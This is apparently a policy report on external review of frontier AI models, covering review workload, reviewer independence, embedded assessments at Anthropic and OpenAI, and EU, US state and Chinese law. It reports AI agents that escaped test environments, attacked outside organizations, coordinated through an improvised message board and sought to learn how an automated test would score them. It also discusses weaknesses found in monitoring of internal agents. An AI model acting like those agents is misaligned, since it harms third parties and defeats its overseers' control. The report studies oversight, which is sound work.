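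### Ways to save reviewers' time

**Reviewers could review only larger advances.** AISI's tiers do this by following a worrying result in a light test with a deeper test. Suppose all 36 models get a five-day light test, 12 of them get ten more days, and six of those get a further 20. The total is 420 team-days for one risk area, 42% less than 720. But if the light test takes ten days, the upper end of AISI's range, the total is 600, only 17% less.

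The main danger is that the light test misses something, and AISI considers it an open question how often that would happen. The risk is greater if models already score near the maximum on a benchmark, because it can't measure further improvement. Small advances can also add up. If a 10% improvement over the previous release triggers a full review, four successive improvements of 8% would never trigger one, although they total 36%. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each model with the last version that had a full review. They would still need separate triggers for new tools and weaker safeguards.

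**Testing can start during training.** OpenAI already gives outsiders early checkpoints, and AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that resemble the final one. Starting early can shorten the wait before release, but it saves little labour because someone still has to test the final version. Results from early versions can also mislead, as they did with Mythos Preview. AISI says nobody has yet worked out how similar a proxy has to be. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even during a 20-day window, so a longer window makes this worse unless the developer stops changing the model.

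Reviewers can save time by reusing some earlier findings. If a company's release procedure has not changed, they do not need to re-examine it for every model. Reusing test results is riskier, because further training could have made a rare failure more common. A sensible compromise is to repeat the tests most likely to reveal a change and reuse the other results, though reviewers may misjudge which tests those are.

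Reviewers could work faster by keeping permanent teams. AISI designs its tests, gets them approved and outlines its report before it receives a model, so its staff can spend the whole review period testing. Standard contracts would also save negotiating time. But permanent teams cost money while they wait for models, and they can become attached to familiar tests. A developer that has seen those tests several times could train its next model to do well on them, even unintentionally.

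**Reviewers could automate more tests.** Software can run thousands of trials overnight, whereas AISI's expert red teams usually try each scenario only once. Deeper access would also reduce the number of runs testers need. But automated tests do not closely resemble how people use a model, and the software may grade answers wrongly. AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. They are more useful for choosing what experts should examine than for replacing the experts.

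**Reviewers could use AI assistance.** A model can summarize documents, search transcripts and grade routine answers. Suppose it makes half of a 20-day review ten times faster. The review then takes 11 days, and a faster assistant could not bring it below ten, because people still have to do the other half. For the first row of the table, 11-day reviews would take about 400 team-days a year. The reviewers would also have to check the assistant's work. It may overlook the same problems as the model under review, especially if both come from the same developer. In the TASTE experiment, the best model was worse than experts at judging safety research. Developers also use AI to speed up their own work, so adopting it may only keep reviewers from falling further behind.

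## Can reviewers be independent of the companies they review?

Reviewers can reach their own conclusions about the evidence they see, but the company under review usually chooses that evidence and often has a say in what they publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely control who pays and how people interpret the results. Developers offered reviewers much more access in 2026 but have mostly kept the power to choose their reviewers.

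### How a developer can influence a review

A conflict of interest can arise even if the reviewer works for free. METR takes no fees, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless a developer lets it in. Suppose a developer invites a reviewer back after each review with probability q. The expected number of further reviews is

q / (1 − q)

If a reviewer has a 90% chance of being rehired after each review, it can expect nine more reviews. If a harsh report permanently lowered that chance to 50%, the reviewer could expect only one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a reviewer can lose by annoying a developer it hopes to work with for years.

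A developer can also influence a review's scope by asking about a danger it has under control and leaving out one it does not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that if reviews are voluntary, companies may be more willing to arrange them when they expect good results. Published reviews would then make the industry look safer than it is, even if every reviewer were honest.

Limits on access and time also weaken a review's conclusions, and readers are less likely to notice these limits. Once the report is written, the developer may redact it or block its publication. A redaction can protect a trade secret or remove the evidence that made a criticism persuasive, and readers usually can't tell which. Even if the developer never uses its right to block publication, as with METR's critique of Anthropic's February risk report, that right can influence the reviewer, who knows about it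 while writing.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outside reviewers get roughly the same access as employees and usually work in the developer's offices. The main purpose is to examine risks that depend on how a company uses its own models. By August 2026, models in internal tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were publicly known to have broken into other organizations' systems. When reviewers work on site, the developer can also keep sensitive material on its own computers, so it can safely show them more.

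METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within a day.

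Rein concluded that the monitoring would probably catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but would miss others. Agents at the time were poor at planning attacks and had little information about the monitoring, and much of his confidence depended on that lack of information. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6.

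The exercise was useful to Anthropic, but other people had little chance to check the findings. Rein gave his 26-page report to the company, and only some of his METR colleagues received a redacted copy. METR announced the exercise in a short post on 25 March and published more detailed findings in May. The March post also invited other developers to host similar exercises, so METR was describing Anthropic's weaknesses to readers who might host its future exercises.

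### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had intended to keep separate communicated through an improvised message board and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The Redwood researcher worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. METR also describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can see where OpenAI had influence.

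OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July, but neither was in scope. As a result, the report is mostly about the agents and contains little on how well OpenAI managed them.

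The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they used their draft reports to point out gaps, OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice and giving them a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This extended a planned two-day visit to six days. METR believes the final data covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. The investigators could not question the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

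The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable and that their biases may have affected its impressions. Checking the results with another company's model would have been useful, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor to process its confidential transcripts.

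METR was free to publish the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed no more than thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. After further comments from OpenAI, METR made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

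METR also acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it worried the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. There is no reason to doubt METR's good faith, but its account is direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence a reviewer's report.

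### The September commitments

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, he committed Anthropic to hosting them continuously, whatever its competitors did. They would have desks and company laptops, and they could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to other parties, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

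Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach, not a commitment to host reviewers.

Six days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

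Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will also pay Accenture, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Company funding is a reasonable way to start quickly, since neither alternative exists yet. But it could also make review on the developer's terms normal. Independent verifiers are increasingly treated as "embedded" assessors, which Kalkar and colleagues see as an early sign of industry capture.

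### Seven questions to settle beforehand

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and its reviewers should settle before they begin. The paper focuses on risks from AI that companies use internally, but six of the questions apply to any embedded assessment.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do reviewers examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
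| How do they gather information? | Through the company's systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees; the developer explains any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods only as an interim measure |
| When do they review? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes; regular reviews where continuous access is not yet feasible |
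| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance, with reviewers keeping editorial control |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions and a published response from the developer |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or another oversight body, or the government | The senior employee first, then the board or oversight body; a route to government as the practice matures |

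The paper argues for continuous access because findings quickly go out of date. Such access has precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps staff permanently on site at the largest ones. But those inspectors work for public authorities with legal powers, while an AI developer can end a voluntary arrangement. The precedents are therefore stronger evidence that on-site review is practical than that reviewers invited by a developer can be independent.

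Developers release models so often that quarterly reports may also come too late to inform a release. When a decision is imminent, prompt warnings to the company and its board would matter more. The published description of METR's pilot at Anthropic mentions no formal procedure for handling a refusal by the company to fix a weakness.

Developers have reasons to resist some of these terms. Reviewers may learn secrets unrelated to the review, and courts may order companies to hand over documents from it. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report it had commissioned about a security breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies that take part accept a risk that their competitors can avoid.

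An exit clause could reassure developers by letting them block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. More companies might then agree to take part, but they would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst. The paper instead recommends giving developers only narrow redaction rights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on non-public information from four developers, is a precedent for publishing without company approval. METR did remove some supporting context without marking every omission.

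### Can an embedded reviewer stay detached?

Reviewers who work beside a company's staff may start to think like them. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

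No study has yet measured this effect at an AI company, and two short pilots were unlikely to reveal it. The risk is still plausible, and other industries take precautions against it. Reviewers can rotate between companies, disclose personal and financial ties, and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. But rotation removes people just as they have learned how a company's systems work, and a long waiting period could deter good recruits.

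A cheaper precaution is to have colleagues who never work on site check the findings. This is useful only if they can see the full evidence, which METR's pilot at Anthropic did not allow.

Chiodo also objects to Amodei's terms on redaction. He thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has already failed on safety. This goes too far, because publishing details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Edwards makes a stronger point when she predicts that redaction decisions will be political and commercial, not technical. A description of how a monitor failed can be both embarrassing and security-sensitive. If Anthropic decides which of these reasons applies, its promise not to hide unfavourable findings is hard to check. It helps if the reviewer states whether the redactions affect the conclusions, but an outside arbiter who could read the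 full text would be better.

Accenture may also have a conflict of interest because it helps companies and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this work as useful experience, but if a significant part of it uses Claude, a damaging finding about Claude could cost Accenture sales. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight at all. Anthropic's announcement cannot settle that question because the company says it is still working out many of the details.

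### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter about embedded evaluation. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they ask all frontier developers to embed evaluators and set five conditions:

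- **Independence.** Developers do not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose possible conflicts.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several organizations with different expertise, which can publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
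- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can expect to continue after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar work see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The OpenAI investigation, which predated the letter, would have met only some of these conditions. METR took no fee and published its terms, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than those terms, a much broader right than the letter allows. Some redactions might have remained under a stricter rule, because OpenAI limited quotations to protect its intellectual property, one of the interests the letter protects.

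For Accenture, the hardest condition to meet would be the ban on other significant business, and the letter does not define "significant". The letter does allow a developer to pay its evaluator. Even if the fee is fixed, the developer can base its decision to renew the contract on the findings. The funding condition is meant to address this, but the letter does not specify how it would work.

The letter is good evidence of what specialists consider necessary, though many signatories lead or work for organizations that could gain work if companies followed its advice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* agrees with the letter but is not fully independent confirmation, because Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper signed the letter and co-wrote the paper.

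### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Reformers can separate reviewers from developers by changing who pays, who chooses, or both. Each of the main options leaves some problem unsolved.

| Method | Risk of capture | Cost | Shortage of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | The largest contributors may seek control of the fund, or developers may still choose their reviewers | Developers share it | Steady income helps organizations recruit and train |
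| Clearing house that assigns reviewers | Developers lose the choice of reviewer, but may try to influence the clearing house | Administration, on top of the reviews | There may be hardly anyone to choose between in specialist fields |
| Accreditation | Excludes reviewers with obvious conflicts, but developers can choose the most lenient of the rest | Fairly low | High standards reduce the supply at first |
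| Public funding | No dependence on developers' money, but possible political pressure | Taxpayers bear it | Government has to compete with developers for staff |

Developers could easily afford a pooled levy. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's operating budget. If six developers split a fund of $100 million a year equally, each would pay about $17 million. If the levy were voluntary and three of them left, the other three would each have to pay about $33 million to maintain the fund. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law.

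Reviewers paid from a pooled fund can still have a conflict of interest. If a developer can choose any reviewer the fund supports, lenient reviewers may get more work. To prevent this, the fund would have to pay reviewers a steady income regardless of who invited them, or someone other than the developer would have to choose the reviewer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearing house that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them with fees from developers that opt in. An auditor's chance of getting more work (q in the earlier formula) would then be the same after a harsh report as after a mild one, provided the clearing house itself remained neutral.

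A federal clearing house might not be neutral. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is partly why it relies on private auditors under government oversight. The clearing house would be open to the same influence, and it would decide who reviewed every participating company. Fixed terms for its leaders and random selection among qualified auditors would reduce this risk.

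Random selection also requires enough auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, notes that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If only two teams can judge a model's knowledge of virology and one has a conflict of interest, the clearing house can only select the other.

A public or professional body could accredit reviewers by checking their competence and financial ties before they take on any work. The Federation compares this to financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than those accounts do. Accreditation would be relatively cheap, and a few US states have started to provide for approved verifiers. But the Frontier Model Forum describes a lack of technical standards,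 which makes it hard to decide what a competent reviewer must be able to do. If the accreditation standard is weak, developers could choose a friendly reviewer who still has official approval.

**Public funding.** A government can pay outside reviewers or employ its own. The UK's AISI is funded by taxpayers, so an unfavourable report costs it no fees, but it still depends on developers' agreement to test their models. Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. It favours research capacity outside the industry that would examine public concerns such as privacy as well as national security. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may itself use the model under review, so public funding can replace a commercial conflict of interest with a political one.

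The strongest arrangement would probably combine compulsory pooled funding, accreditation, and assignment of reviewers by a neutral body, but there are too few reviewers to cover every model at first. A clearing house could instead let developers keep their chosen reviewers and assign a second team to a random quarter of releases. With 36 major releases a year and 20 working days for each review, the second reviews would take 180 team-days for one risk area, less than a year's work for a single team. If the assigned reviewers regularly found serious problems that the chosen ones had missed, the public would have evidence of leniency, though differences in skill could also explain the gap. Developers would still have to admit reviewers they had not chosen, which no voluntary scheme can force them to do.

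## What testing and auditing do laws require?

China and the European Union can make a developer accept testers it did not choose. Chinese regulators can do so before a service opens to the public, while the EU's powers are mainly suited to models already on the market. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish what they are doing about catastrophic risks, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. The UK has no law on frontier models, so its official testers need developers' consent.

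A yearly audit checks whether a company followed its rules over the year, which is different from testing a model before release. If a developer releases a model every two months, one audit will cover about six releases, most of them already public by the time of the audit.

### European Union: outside tests, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models that were trained with less computation but are just as capable. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

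Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by red teaming, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not require an outsider to do any of the testing.

That requirement comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, though a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. A signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each relevant systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

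- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the developer already has good reason to consider safe. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no other change that would increase the risk.
- The developer started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

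The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organizations can test for biological or chemical risks. A developer could search honestly, find no evaluator and release the model without any outside test, because the code does not require it to wait until one becomes available.

By the time the developer puts the model on the market, it must give a model report setting out its evidence to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If it acts in good faith, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public may get a summary. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to reply or approve the report.

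### What the Commission and its experts can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, which can include its source code. If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market.

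The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing to give the evaluators access. A reviewer working under a voluntary agreement has no comparable penalty to rely on.

The Commission's powers are more useful for removing a dangerous model than for preventing its release, because the Commission must gather evidence before it can stop a model, and the Act has no waiting period in which to do so. A company that releases a model on the day it submits its report could have millions of users before an official has finished reading the report.

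The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who may not have ties to the developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can respond by evaluating the model, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. This is the closest thing in EU or US law to a standing expert panel on frontier models, but it does not routinely review models before release and cannot veto their release.

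### Who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator?

The strength of the code's requirement depends on how it defines an acceptable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 where the AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organizations took part. Evaluators would need to understand the particular risk, be skilled in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

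Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its response in October and says its views may change as the field develops.

A published score would help the AI Office challenge a developer that had hired a friendly or inexperienced evaluator. But if very few organizations score well, more developers could truthfully claim that they found nobody qualified and use the code's second exception. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping a list of available evaluators who meet the standard.

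The Commission also tried having evaluators check one another's work at a workshop in spring 2025, to inform secondary legislation on how evaluations must be conducted (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*). It told EU lawmakers that it planned no more workshops.

This comes closer to scientific refereeing than most outside reviews do, because the people judging the evaluation have run such tests themselves. They could notice a badly configured task or a model that had too small a budget, but only if they can see the transcripts and settings. Bertuzzi notes that peer review might increase AI companies' worries about confidentiality. One workshop is too little evidence to show whether such review improves evaluations.

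### The first enforcement cases

The first serious test of the Commission's powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organizations in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

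Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a speech that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She had told the scientific panel a few days earlier that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission is therefore already checking developers' use of outside evaluators.

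In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

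Any case would probably depend on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents, since they happened during testing. The Bloomberg report's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The lawyers have a good argument that the exemption's wording covers the tests themselves. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organizations. The Commission would have difficulty applying that exclusion, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial and nobody planned these attacks. The exemption would be harder to rely on if any of the models involved was already on the EU market at the time.

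A decision in the companies' favour would leave a gap in the law where some of the most serious incidents have occurred. The code's external tests would still matter, because the Commission could act against a developer that put a model on the market without the required assessment. But the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model that a company used only in its own research.

### California, New York and Illinois: publish your own rules and follow them

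Three US states have frontier AI laws, and the laws are much alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Without a federal statute, these state laws impose the main legal duties that US frontier developers have towards the public on catastrophic risk.

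All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Further training counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company with an equally powerful model has to publish basic facts about the model but not a summary of its risk assessment.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. This definition excludes discrimination and most privacy violations, however many people they affect.

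A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it will do in that case. Before or when it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. In the report, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can include all this in its system card, as the leading companies mostly did already.

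The laws do not specify what a developer must test, how well a model must perform or how much time outside reviewers should get. A developer's framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the developer decides what that involves. The developer may also publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, so state officials and the public can receive the report on launch day, when it is too late to comment on the decision to release.

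The laws turn some voluntary promises into duties. If a developer's framework promises an outside biological test before every major release and the developer skips one, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. A developer that made no such promise would not face that penalty. This gives companies a reason to write cautious, vague frameworks, although a vague one could attract public criticism.

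California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get some power to verify companies' claims. So far, the law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The study argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

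New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is considerably weaker than the bill legislators passed in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and does not contain the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

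New York will require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services that will receive them is very small. It hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's requirements may become stricter, because the department has broad authority to make rules and the governor has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill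 switch".

New York has a filing requirement that resembles licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact details, not the safety of its models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, which is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois has a similar filing duty with the same daily penalty.

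### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. This version predates the final Act, so some details may have changed before the governor signed it. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The auditor must have, or be able to hire, people with expertise in frontier model safety.

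The audit covers compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. The auditor must describe any material departure from these rules and assess the company's internal controls. The bill does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether its risks are acceptable, so a developer could set a very high threshold for danger, follow its own rules and receive a clean report. Kalkar and colleagues nevertheless present these as audits of catastrophic risk assessments.

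The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. METR has had to negotiate access to such documents case by case, and the legal right to them may prove to be the most valuable part of the law.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The bill does not clearly require the developer to give them an unredacted report, though its section on public records mentions unredacted reports in their possession, so its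 drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one.

The bill sets a date when developers must start hiring auditors but no deadline for finishing the audits. It also gives nobody the power to halt a release because of an audit. If a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's maximum penalties are the same.

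For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty would be 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty would be $600 million. The largest developers may worry more about the publicity than about an Illinois penalty, which is one reason the rules on redaction matter. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by AEI, a Washington think tank, summarizes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even with the audit, none of the three laws requires an independent test of a model before release.

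### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

California and Connecticut have also created official recognition for private reviewers, but neither state obliges a developer to use them.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private expert bodies that the state will approve to assess AI systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements and selection criteria. The agency must also decide how it would suspend an IVO for a conflict of interest, a false statement or poor cybersecurity. The 2028 deadline is for the agency's rules, so the first designations could come later, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the deadline for IVOs to be designated.

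The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model. An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. The agency must consider whether an IVO applicant is free of the assessed company's control, which is a useful check, but the company can still choose any approved IVO.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law treats the fact that the system was audited to a recognized standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Registration is due by 2029.

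Connecticut's pilot, enacted in May 2026, allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs. They will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and a company whose system passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. According to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US laws, the pilot focuses on whole systems rather than on frontier models specifically. It could therefore test whether companies will pay for voluntary verification, but it may not produce reviews of new frontier models. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

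### China: assessment before a public launch

China comes closest to requiring permission. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the underlying model. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

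Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators apply this rule to chatbots for the general public. The provider runs the assessment itself or hires an outside firm, then submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves, and the national regulator also takes part in the decision. A service that needs a filing cannot lawfully open to the public without one, so officials can stop a launch by not accepting the filing.

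A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, TC260-003, specifies what the provider should test. It lists 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Text that incites people to overthrow the state |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnic or gender bias |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property |
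| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to someone's reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialized services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate answers in medicine |

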